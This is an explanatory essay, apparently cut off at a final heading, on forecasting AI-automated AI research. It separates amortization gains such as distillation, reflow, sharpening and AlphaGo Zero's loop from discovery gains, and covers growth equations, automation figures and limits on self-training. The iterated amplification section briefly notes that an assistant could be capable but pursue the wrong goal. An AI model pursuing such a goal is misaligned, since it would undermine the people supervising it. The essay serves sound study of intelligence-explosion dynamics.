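# Amortization gains and discovery gains in forecasts of automated AI research

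## How forecasts of automated AI research count progress

A forecast of automated AI research is an estimate of how fast AI would improve once AI systems, rather than people, did most of the research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that the invention of an "ultraintelligent machine" would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. Forecasters now try to put numbers on this process, most of them with a single quantity, the level of AI software, and an equation for how research raises that level. That quantity combines improvements with quite different origins.

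Two imaginary laboratories show why that might be a problem. Each has an AI model that solves a certain class of programming problem for ten dollars of computing per problem. The model is a neural network, and what it can do depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Training adjusts those weights until the outputs improve. Most of the ten dollars pays for search, which means generating and comparing many candidate answers each time the model is used. To compare them, each laboratory needs a verifier, which is anything that distinguishes good answers from bad ones. Both laboratories use a suite of tests, but a verifier could also be a proof checker if the problem were to prove a theorem.

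One laboratory now tries distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of a stronger or slower model or procedure. Its staff run the expensive system on a few million problems, keep the programs that pass the tests, and train a smaller model to write such programs directly. The cost per problem falls to one dollar. The other laboratory runs several hundred small experiments with different training methods, finds a method that works far better than its staff expected, and uses it to train a smaller model that matches the old one, which also lowers its cost per problem to one dollar.

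The standard forecasting method counts amortization gains and discovery gains in the same way. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) defines a doubling of software as being able to run twice as many copies of an AI system on the same hardware at unchanged capability. The paper applies this unit to the period after AI can do all AI research, and acknowledges that the unit is less clear before then. A tenfold cut in running cost therefore counts as a tenfold rise in software, or about 3.3 doublings, however the laboratory achieved it. The paper lists distillation among the improvements to running efficiency.

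The two laboratories differ in what they can do next. The distilling laboratory has made an amortization gain, an improvement that lets a system get results it could already reach, but faster or with less computation. It used extra computation once, in training, so that later answers no longer need the slow computation. Distilling the same material again will yield little. The laboratory needs harder problems or a longer search, and the distilled model may or may not make those feasible. The experimenting laboratory has made a discovery gain, an improvement that depends on information from outside the system, in this case the outcomes of its training runs. Its new method may well carry over to later models. But to find another method as good, its staff must run more experiments, which take time and computing power however many researchers there are. To predict when the next tenfold improvement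 will come, it would therefore help to know which kind of gain a laboratory has made.

### Software progress, effective compute and the loop

Software progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given capability, through better algorithms or data. The research group Epoch AI tracks it using this definition in *AI software progress*. This literature uses "software" very broadly. Eth and Davidson include the network's architecture, the training algorithm, the data, later fine-tuning, the wording of prompts and the scaffolding, meaning the programs around a model that let it use tools or work in several steps. Everything else is hardware, meaning more or better chips.

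Forecasters often multiply hardware and software gains into a single measure called effective compute. Suppose a developer trains this year's model with four times as much computing power as last year's, using methods that get sixteen times as much out of each unit. The new model is as good as one trained with last year's methods on 64 times last year's computing power. The figures are Eth and Davidson's guesses at recent yearly growth, which they call incredibly rough. The sixteen includes an allowance for new capabilities that nobody can measure well.

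Takeoff speed is how fast AI capabilities rise once AI does most AI research. Forecasts often express it as years of progress compressed into a shorter time. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden guess there is about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of progress, at recent rates, into less than one year.

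*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism behind such numbers as a loop. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems. The paper's authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper is not an independent check on the earlier analysis. It concentrates on software because a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas producing better chips usually means waiting years for factories.

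### The growth equation

The equation that forecasters use comes from the economics of innovation. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* traces it to a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the level of software and L the amount of research labour. The growth rate of A, its proportional change per year, is

(1/A) · dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

The constant δ (delta) only fixes the units. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the speed of progress depends on the number of people working at the same time. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the speed of progress. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1. At 0.6, doubling the staff speeds progress by a factor of 2^0.6, about 1.5. The exponent β (beta) describes ideas becoming harder to find. When β is positive, each doubling of software divides the growth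 rate a constant staff can achieve by 2^β.

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Software can then grow at a steady rate only if L^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, so A must grow λ/β times as fast as L. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. Eth and Davidson define r more intuitively as the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

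Now let AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of computing power C. The amount of research labour is then the computing power multiplied by the research that each unit of it can support:

L = C · A

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate on the order of ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that a model produces about half a million tokens on a research task that would take a person one working day. OpenAI could therefore do the work of roughly 20 million human researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's.

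Put C · A in the place of L, and the growth rate becomes

(1/A) · dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Everything on the right is constant except A. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive, and every improvement in software raises the rate of further improvement. If λ is smaller, progress fades. If the two are equal, software grows exponentially at an unchanging rate. The condition for acceleration is therefore λ > β, or r > 1. (The estimates that Chan and colleagues cite centre on values between 1.2 and 1.9, with wide uncertainty.)

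How quickly software progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio, r. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5, and each doubling of software takes about 87% as long as the one before. With λ = 1.2 and β = 0.8, r is still 1.5, but each doubling takes only 76% as long as the one before.

Eth and Davidson give a toy version that needs no exponents. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, so that the second needs three, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over one month, and so on, and the infinite series is over by the end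 of the eighth month. Progress can't actually continue forever, because software must at some point run into physical limits, and r must fall below 1 before then. But Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect those limits to lie just above human level.

The toy model counts every paper equally, whether it reports a distilled model or a new way of training. The full equation doesn't distinguish between them either. Immediately after their tenfold savings, both imaginary laboratories can run ten times as many AI researchers on the hardware they own. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, a forecaster would predict that progress at each laboratory becomes 10^0.2, or about 1.6, times as fast. The equation also uses the same δ, λ and β for the next doubling at both laboratories, although one may have little left to distil.

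Forecasters know that A combines different kinds of progress, but they usually divide it into efficiency and capability improvements rather than amortization and discovery gains. An efficiency improvement lets a new system do the old tasks with less computing, while a capability improvement lets it do things the old one could not. Eth and Davidson give two successors of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as examples, of which GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly a cheaper version and GPT-4 a more capable one. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how A should weigh the two kinds of improvement, so they consider two pure cases. If all progress makes models cheaper to run, L is proportional to A by simple arithmetic. If all progress makes training more efficient, the developer gets better researchers instead of more of them, and the proportionality becomes an assumption, which they call "potentially questionable". Existing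 estimates of r measure training efficiency, so they fall under the second case, where the assumption is needed.

This division classifies improvements by what they do, regardless of where they came from. An efficiency gain can come from distillation or from a lucky experiment, as it did in the two laboratories. A capability gain can also come from either. If distillation lets a model immediately answer questions that used to take a week of search, the model will look more capable to anyone who could never run the week-long search.

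### How much of the research AI does

The substitution L = C · A holds only when AI systems do all of the research. By late 2026 they did a good deal of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic thinks this estimate is also somewhat too high.

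In a July note, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated how much research output would increase if researchers produced eight times as much code. If they used to spend half their time on code, a standard production formula gives the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times the output. If AI speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes are serious, the estimate drops to between 2.3 and 2.7 times. The calculation leaves out any help AI gives with tasks other than coding, and including it would raise the figure. It also treats new code as equivalent to old code, although AI-written code may simply be longer.

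In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provided a more direct measure, grading research work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Chan and colleagues report that the share led by Claude, with people giving high-level instructions and supervising, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. None of the work was fully autonomous, but over 90% was at the level of collaboration or above. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from samples of its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades, so the 26% figure depends on that model's judgement.

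OpenAI reports using AI assistance in practically all parts of the company, and Google reports using AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work on code, technical design and research ideas. Some developers, including OpenAI, also voluntarily track indicators of automation, but Chan and colleagues find the reporting incomplete and uneven. Outside confirmation is scarce. METR's evaluators had extensive access to Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret what they saw.

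Making researchers faster does not speed up AI progress by the same factor. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an author at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guesses that the overall pace of AI progress would double if every researcher worked about five times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes. If that uplift really is fourfold, researchers would have to work forty times as fast, which the Redwood author thinks would much more than double the pace. The disagreement is about how much of AI progress comes from researchers' labour.

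### Four frictions

Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could hold back the loop. The simple equation includes only one, diminishing returns, which covers both ideas becoming harder to find and researchers getting in each other's way. Chan and colleagues judge from the evidence that diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion, but caution that there is little data and the models are stylized.

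The second friction is the need for computing power and data. The equation L = C · A assumes that every chip runs researchers, leaving none to test their ideas. Real research also needs experiment compute, the computing power used for those tests. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that a software-driven explosion is not possible. More efficient algorithms would not help by themselves, because they increase the effective size of experiments and training runs by the same factor. The outlook is quite different if small experiments are a good guide to large systems. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and want more data. They also expect that after 2028 the supply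 of internet text will not keep up with even the present pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed, but in a field like biology, checking an attempt may require a slow and costly measurement.

The third is tasks that are hard to automate. If AI could do only 95% of the work, people could put twenty times the effort into the remaining 5%, but the work as a whole would go at most twenty times as fast. Anthropic has already seen a mild form of this. As Claude wrote more code, human review became the bottleneck. The company also says that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue. Nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

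The last friction is training time. A large training run can take three months or more, which limits how short the generation time can be, meaning the time from one improved AI system to the next one it helps to build. The growth equation has no such minimum, since A rises continuously and every improvement takes effect immediately. A developer could avoid some of the waiting by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, or by using more efficient methods to reach a given capability in a shorter run. Chan and colleagues find it unclear how far either approach can go.

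## How search gets trained into a model's weights

The distilling laboratory cut its cost per problem from ten dollars to one by training a smaller model on the results of an expensive search. This idea is older than large language models and comes from statistics, where it is called amortized inference.

Inference here means working backwards from an observation to its likely causes. For example, a doctor who sees a set of symptoms wants to know how probable each disease is. Statisticians call these probabilities the posterior, and in most realistic problems nobody can calculate them exactly. A common workaround, variational inference, takes a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and adjusts the centre and width until the curve fits the posterior as closely as possible. This takes many steps, which have to be repeated for each new patient.

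Amortized inference replaces the repeated rounds with a neural network. The statistician trains the network on many cases until it can output good settings immediately from a set of symptoms. Training takes far more computation than one patient's calculation, but each later patient requires very little, so the average computation per patient falls as the number of patients grows. Accountants similarly amortize the price of a machine by spreading it over its years of use.

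### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post written at the AI company Conjecture, applies the idea to AI systems in general. A direct optimizer works on each problem when it arrives. The classic example is a game program that searches a tree of moves and countermoves before every move, and can keep searching for as long as it is allowed to run. An amortized optimizer uses a dataset of problems and good solutions to learn a function that maps one to the other, then applies that function to new problems.

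A reader's comment under the post puts the difference into cleaner mathematics than the post itself. Slightly adapted, a direct optimizer faced with a problem x computes

answer(x) = the y that minimizes L(y, x)

where L measures how bad the candidate answer y is. It does this again for every x. An amortized optimizer solves a different minimization problem, and solves it only once:

φ* = the φ that minimizes the average of ℓ(y, f_φ(x)) over a dataset of solved problems (x, y)

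Here φ (phi) stands for the weights of the network f, and ℓ measures how far the network's output is from the known solution. After training, computing the answer f_φ*(x) to a new problem x takes one run of the network.

The difficulty is getting the solved problems. In the distilling laboratory they came from a direct optimizer, the expensive search.

Millidge argues that the two kinds of optimizer would differ even with unlimited computing power. A direct optimizer would find the best answer, while an amortized optimizer would perfectly model the solutions in its dataset, which may not include the best one. Suppose someone asks a language model for a textbook from the year 2100. Its training data contains only present-day speculation about what such a book might say, so imitating that data more accurately brings the model no closer to writing the real book. Likewise, in chess, a program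 that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computation, while an amortized player needs millions of games to learn from.

Another reader replied that this depends on how the developer uses the computation. Fitting a fixed dataset more closely has a limit, but a developer could also use the computation to generate more solved problems, so that the dataset keeps growing. The strongest game programs do this, and they also combine the two kinds of optimization during play. A trained network picks out a few promising moves so the search can skip the rest, and its estimate of who is winning lets the search stop before the game is over.

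The main objection in the comments is that the distinction may not hold inside a trained network. Millidge thinks a network would struggle to carry out a powerful search internally, because a single run has a fixed number of steps and no obvious way to branch and backtrack. One commenter calls this overconfident because the space of possible networks is very large, nobody knows what internal search would require, and language models are good at imitating people who plan. Another replies that apparent planning could come from many learned rules of thumb. Millidge partly concedes the point in a postscript, noting that language models can learn to solve linear regression problems inside the network, perhaps by an iterative method, and that a model that writes out its reasoning can use that text as working memory.

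If trained networks search internally, training can give a model a search method as well as stored solutions. The model might then solve problems quite unlike those in its training data, and it would be harder to predict where an amortization gain stops.

### When training pays for itself

Researchers use pass@k to mean the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task in 1% of its attempts, the attempts succeed or fail independently, and a perfect verifier recognises every correct answer. Pass@1 is then 1%. The chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so pass@300 is about 95%.

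The developer now trains the model on the successful attempts. Suppose this works very well, and a single attempt at a new task of the same kind succeeds 95% of the time. The model could already reach that success rate with 300 attempts, so this is an amortization gain. If the developer keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer, the average number of attempts per success falls from 1/0.01, which is 100, to 1/0.95, which is about 1.05. If the training costs as much as 10 million attempts, it pays for itself after

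10,000,000 / (100 − 1.05) ≈ 101,000 successes.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Toby Ord gives rough figures for a GPT-4-class model of a trillion weights, ten trillion tokens of training text and a thousand tokens per answer. On these figures, the total computation used for answers overtakes that used for the main training run after ten billion answers. That is not many for a popular model, and commercial models apparently pass that point.

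Most of the saving comes from the first increases in the success rate. If training had raised the rate only to 10%, the average would have dropped from 100 attempts to 10, which is about nine tenths of the saving. Distilling the same material a second time therefore yields little. If the developer spent another 10 million attempts' worth of computation to move from 95% to 99%, each success would save only about 0.04 of an attempt, and it would take some 235 million successes to save as much computation as the training used.

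This budget would almost certainly gain nothing on a task that the model solves once in a billion attempts, since spending all of it on attempts would give only about a 1% chance of a single success. On the 1% task, the same 10 million attempts would produce about 100,000 correct answers to train on. Enough attempts would eventually solve the harder task too, but so would enough random typing, so this doesn't show that the task is already within the model's reach. In practice, a single round of amortization can only train in solutions that the developer can afford to search for.

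The 95% figure also requires every task to have the same 1% chance of success. If the model always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the other ninety-nine, its average success rate is still 1%, but 300 attempts at each task solve no more tasks than one attempt does.

### Reflow: an image generator trained on its own images

Image generators are an unusually clean example of amortization because developers can speed them up by training them on only their own output. A flow model turns an image of random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, a neural network takes the unfinished image and outputs a velocity, meaning how much and in which direction every pixel should change. Good pictures are slow to produce because each step requires another run of the network. *Flow Straight and Fast* (Liu, Gong and Liu, 2022) introduced a type of flow model called rectified flow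 and a procedure called reflow that reduces the number of steps.

The initial training pairs real images with noise at random. For a noise image X0 and a real image X1, the training program picks a time t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

X_t = t · X1 + (1 − t) · X0

The network receives the mixture and learns to output X1 − X0, the straight line from the noise to the image. Because the pairs are random, many of these lines cross. At a crossing, the same input has two different targets, and the network minimizes its error by outputting their average. As a result, the trained model's paths from noise to image bend. A program that took large steps along the initial direction would miss the bends and produce a poor image.

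For reflow, the developer draws fresh noise, runs the trained model slowly to the end, and stores the noise together with the picture it led to. After collecting many such pairs, the developer trains a new model exactly as before, but on these pairs instead of the random ones. The old model's own paths cannot cross, since at any given point and time its network outputs only one velocity. The new pairs therefore fit together better than random ones. The straight lines between them conflict less, so the new model needs less averaging and its paths bend less. On a perfectly straight path, the initial velocity v already points at the finished picture, and one step is enough:

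X1 = X0 + v(X0, 0)

Liu and colleagues prove that repeating the procedure straightens the paths. They define S as the average squared difference between the velocity along a path and the straight line from its start to its end. After K rounds, at least one of the models has an S no larger than the average squared distance between the original noise and images, divided by K. They also prove that a perfectly trained model reproduces the distribution of the images in its training pairs. Ideal reflow therefore reduces the computation needed to make pictures without changing their distribution, which makes it close to a pure amortization gain.

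Real training is imperfect. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The scores are Fréchet inception distances, which measure how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower scores are better.

| Model | One step | One step, after distillation | Many steps (runs of the network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 378 | 6.18 | 2.58 (127) |
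| After one reflow | 12.21 | 4.85 | 3.36 (110) |
| After two reflows | 8.15 | 5.21 | 3.96 (104) |

One round of reflow turns a useless one-step model into a respectable one. The distillation column comes from an extra stage in which a network learns to jump directly from the stored noise to the stored picture. The best one-step score, 4.85, takes one run of the network instead of the 127 that the initial model uses at full length, but it is clearly worse than that model's 2.58. A second reflow makes the distilled model slightly worse. Each reflow also worsens the full-length model. Liu and colleagues find that reflow helps when a model takes fewer than about 80 steps and hurts when it takes more. They attribute the harm to accumulating errors in the estimated velocities and advise against many rounds.

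*Analyzing and Mitigating Model Collapse in Rectified Flow Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) connects this decline to model collapse, the deterioration of models repeatedly trained on their own output. The paper analyses a linear network that learns to remove noise from data. If each new version trains only on the outputs of the last, an upper limit on the size of the network's weights shrinks by a constant factor every round, so after enough rounds its outputs are close to zero. The paper proves that mixing in real data prevents this. Reflow trains on pairs of noise and images, however, and real images come without matching noise, so Zhu and colleagues generate the noise by running the flow backwards from each image.

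The new model apparently needs both generated examples that cover the old model's whole range and real ones that correct its errors. *Balanced conic rectified flow* (2025) reports that reflow on only 60,000 generated pairs improved one-step quality but worsened multi-step quality, because the model overfit a narrow sample. Keeping the paths to real images intact reduced the damage. But when training used only real images, one-step quality rose slightly while full-length quality fell steadily.

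### Sharpening: a language model as its own verifier

Reflow trains the new model on whatever the old one produces. A language model can instead be trained on only its better answers if something can tell good answers from bad ones, and to some extent the model itself can do that. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) ask why this should help, since the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, implies that a model cannot create new information by processing its own output. Their explanation is that the useful knowledge is already in the model but takes a lot of computation to extract. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a model may be able to recognise a good response that it rarely writes.

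Huang and colleagues call the remedy sharpening, which is any process that shifts a model towards responses with a high self-reward. A self-reward is a score for responses based only on the model itself, such as its confidence or its verdict when prompted to judge the response. Their theorems use the simplest score, log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives the response y to the prompt x. The ideal sharpened model therefore always gives the response that, as a whole, has the highest probability under the original model.

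A language model does not always produce its most likely complete response, because it writes one token at a time and the most likely next token may not lead to that response. Suppose a model starts its response with token A 60% of the time and with token B 40% of the time. After A it chooses evenly among ten continuations, while after B it always continues in the same way. Picking the most likely token at each step leads to a response with a probability of only 6%, although the response that starts with B has a probability of 40%. In the worst case, finding the most likely response is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always works. Huang and colleagues prove that picking the most likely token at each step is sure to find the most likely response if that response has a probability above one half.

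The formal definition of sharpening allows for two kinds of imperfection. If y*(x) is the original model's most likely response to a prompt x, a new model is (ε, δ)-sharpened when it gives y*(x) with probability at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, for example, the new model gives that response at least nine times out of ten on at least 95% of prompts.

To produce such a model, a developer can take n prompts, sample N responses to each, keep the response with the highest self-reward and train the model on those. The method is the same as in the 1% example, except that the model's own score replaces the perfect verifier. How well it works depends on what Huang and colleagues call the coverage coefficient:

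C = average over prompts of 1 / π(y*(x) | x)

This is the average number of samples the original model needs before it happens to produce its own likeliest response. The main theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − ρ, the fraction of prompts on which the trained model falls short is at most of the order of

log(M/ρ) / (δ · n) + C / N*

where M is the number of models the training process could choose from, and N* is the number of responses per prompt apart from a factor that depends on δ. The two parts of the sum correspond to two ways of failing. With too few prompts, the new model does not learn the pattern, and with too few responses per prompt, the search never comes across the answer it is supposed to teach. To bring the total below ε, the developer needs a number of samples proportional to C/ε², ignoring logarithms and δ. The paper also proves a lower bound of nearly the same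 form, so in the worst case no method that only samples from the model and looks up probabilities can do much better.

This kind of average depends heavily on the hardest prompts. If a model gives its likeliest response with probability 10% on half of the prompts and 0.1% on the other half, its average chance is about 5%, but C is 505 because the hard half needs a thousand samples per prompt. If y* typically comes up once in a billion samples, C is about a billion. Huang and colleagues point to evidence that coverage is often good in practice. They also describe two ways to do better than the lower bound. One varies the number of samples from prompt to prompt. The other uses reinforcement learning that explores unusual responses, which can remove the need for good coverage if the set of possible models has a helpful structure.

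The theorem doesn't guarantee that the most likely response is correct. If a model is confidently wrong, sharpening makes it wrong more consistently. Huang and colleagues tested whether more likely responses are better, using seven models and six tasks. Choosing the most likely of 50 complete responses was often more accurate than choosing the most likely token at each step. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, assigned noticeably higher probability to correct answers to mathematics problems than to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues then trained some of the models on the selected responses and found that much of the benefit could be moved into the weights, at least for the combinations of model and task they tried.

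The theorem also assumes that the new model can represent the results of the search. This is easier for parallel search, such as best-of-N sampling, where each attempt is independent, than for a long chain of reasoning, where each step builds on the one before. A network that answers immediately has only a fixed number of layers in which to do the same work as that chain. Huang and colleagues cite theoretical results that this kind of serial computation cannot be amortized. A developer might teach a model to reason more briefly, but some problems will still require step-by-step reasoning.

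### Repeated rounds: AlphaGo Zero

A single round of training cannot use successes that the search never finds. Repeated rounds can eventually reach them, because a better model makes the next search more effective. Suppose a task consists of three steps, and the model gets each one right once in a thousand attempts. It completes the whole task once in a billion attempts, so training on the whole task is impractical. But if the developer can check the steps separately and train the model to a 50% success rate on each, the model will complete the task once in eight attempts. A second round of training can then use those successes.

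The best-known example of such a loop is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, which started with random weights and learned without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the method. A neural network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win. Before every move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores 1,600 possible continuations in about 0.4 seconds. The search favours moves that the network gives a high probability, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves it has rarely tried. The network evaluates the position at the end of each continuation. The program then chooses a move based on how often the search visited each one, and these choices are usually much stronger than those the network would make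 without search.

The program plays complete games against itself in this way, and the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error in predicting the winner, where z is the actual result and v is the network's estimate. The middle term grows when the network's move probabilities p differ from the search's probabilities π (a different π from the one in the sharpening theorem). The last term keeps the weights θ from growing too large. After training, the network's output for a position before any search is closer to what the search produced after 1,600 continuations. The program then searches again with the improved network.

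Ord describes this as a ladder. Search amplifies a network into a stronger player, and training distils that player into a new network. The new network is not quite as strong as the old one with search, but it is stronger than the old one alone, so adding search to it produces a player better than any before. In the games between copies, the difficulty adjusts itself. A beginner who played only champions would never win and would learn little from the results, but a program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. (Whether the rules of Go, which decide those games, count as outside information is open to argument.)

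The first training run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. The second run used a network with twice as many blocks of layers and lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. If the program retrained after every 25,000 games, the figure Ord gives for a round, the second run had roughly 1,160 rounds of about 50 minutes each. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that each round improved the program slightly.

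At the end of the second run, the program had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. On this scale, a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning. AlphaGo Lee had a rating of 3,739. The rating without search is perhaps more remarkable, because the network ran only once per move and played the move it rated highest, without looking ahead. Ord puts this at roughly the level of a human professional. It is also within 90 points of AlphaGo Fan, which searched using 176 graphics processors when it beat the European champion two years earlier, in 2015.

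But the remaining gap of 2,130 points is very large. Ord says the program plateaued when the network could no longer meaningfully improve at predicting the search's choices. The search still played far better than the network, so there was plenty left to learn, but this network could not learn it. One likely reason is that part of the search is serial. For example, a "ladder" in Go is a capturing sequence that can run across the whole board, and a player has to follow it move by move to work out whether it succeeds. Human beginners learn ladders early, but Silver and colleagues were surprised to find that AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training.

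A system's amortization gap is the difference between what it can do with little compute now and what it could do with little compute if its weights held everything its search can find. AlphaGo Zero shows that a large difference between a system's performance with and without search does not always mean further training will bring large gains. A network of that size and design may be unable to learn part of what search adds.

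The plateau also depends on the network's design, which the loop doesn't change and which determines how much of the search the network can learn. Silver and colleagues compared four designs, all trained on the same self-play games. Using residual connections, which let information skip layers, added more than 600 rating points. Using one network for both moves and evaluations, instead of two, added about 600 more. The researchers found these improvements by building and measuring the alternatives, so by the definitions used here they were discovery gains.

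### Whether language models can repeat the loop

Two other groups arrived at the same idea independently in 2017. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber called it expert iteration, with the search as the expert and the network as its apprentice. Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety, proposed a version that became known as iterated distillation and amplification. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes it as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A person works with several copies of an AI assistant, and together they can do more than either could alone. Training then produces a new assistant that does as well as the whole team, and the person next works with copies of that one. *AI Alignment* stresses that both steps need safe methods, since an assistant could be capable but pursue the wrong goal.

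Ord suggested in February 2025 that developers could apply the loop to language models. They would start with a model that answers immediately, such as GPT-4o, and amplify it by letting it reason at length before answering, as OpenAI's o1 does. They would then train a new model to give the same final answers without the hidden reasoning. If that worked, the new model would be more capable without using more compute per answer, and the developers could amplify it the same way. Each round might take much less time than a new model's main training run. This matters for takeoff speed because long training runs are one thing that could slow the loop down.

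In a less ambitious version, developers use a reasoning model to write training data for the next model. They could generate proofs and programs until some pass a check, then add those to the training text. For essays, Ord suggests several rounds of editing, then an assessment of originality and errors. People were already speculating at the time that OpenAI had used many runs of o1 to train its successor, o3.

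Ord thinks the loop could take language models a long way, but is not at all sure that it would. It might plateau quickly, its rounds might be too slow or too numerous, or developers might need years of engineering to make it work. The earlier examples suggest that trouble is most likely where results can't be checked reliably. AlphaGo Zero could play 29 million games against itself without collapsing because the rules gave a correct result for every game, whereas reflow, which has no verifier, began to lose quality after a single round. Mathematics and programming are closer to Go in this respect. An essay has no final score, and a model that grades its own essays may just become more confident in its existing taste.

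Long reasoning is also the kind of serial computation that is hard to train into a network's weights. Training a model to skip its reasoning, as Ord describes, may therefore work for problems where the reasoning is mostly a search for the right idea, but fail where each step depends on the last. Larger networks can absorb more reasoning, but they use more compute every time they run, so a developer who had to enlarge the model in every round would lose some of the compute saved. Ord lists rapidly growing networks among the possible obstacles.

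## What counts as new information

The common explanation that distillation brings out what a system already implicitly knows is far too broad if taken literally. A program that contains the rules of Go could work out perfect play given unlimited time, so in a sense it knows perfect play before its first game. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sketches a proof that self-improvement is impossible, which rests on this sense of knowing. Suppose a program cannot solve a problem, rewrites itself, and then solves it. Because the original program did the rewriting, it could solve the problem after all, so it has not improved. The same reasoning implies that anyone who writes down a set of axioms has already proved every theorem that follows from them.

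There is a more careful version of the argument, which comes from information theory:

1. Processing data cannot add information about the world.
2. A model that trains on its own output only processes data it already has.
3. Therefore self-training cannot add knowledge.

### The data-processing inequality

The first premise is a theorem. It concerns mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the theorem to language models. Let X stand for whatever makes answers right or wrong, D for the training data and Z for the trained model. There are two ways to split the information that D and Z together carry about X:

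I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z)

The vertical bar means "for someone who already has". If training uses only D and some random numbers, the model adds nothing for someone who already has the data, so the second term is zero. The last term cannot be negative. That leaves

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

If a model Z_t generates all the training data for its successor Z_{t+1}, the same steps show that I(X; Z_{t+1}) is at most I(X; Z_t). Random sampling makes the successor's data more varied but adds no information about X, because the random numbers are independent of X.

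Suppose a model has seen 100 tosses of a bent coin, 60 of them heads. It estimates the chance of heads at 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.05. It can then generate a million synthetic tosses, and an estimate based on those will have a standard error of only 0.0005. But the synthetic tosses centre on 0.6 whatever the real coin's chance of heads is, so learning more about the coin requires more real tosses.

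The second premise holds only for a closed loop, in which no signal from outside affects the training. If the developer also uses an outside signal S, such as a laboratory measurement, the limit rises to

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

A loop can be open in this way without any people in it. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, doubt that an intelligence explosion is near, but they point out that an AI scientist could read instruments and run experiments with little human help. Such a system would still receive new information, so the argument against self-training does not apply to a laboratory that runs experiments, however much of its work AI does.

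The conclusion does not follow even for a closed loop, because it substitutes "knowledge" for "information". The two are the same only for a reasoner who has already worked out everything the data imply.

### What a limited reasoner gains by computing

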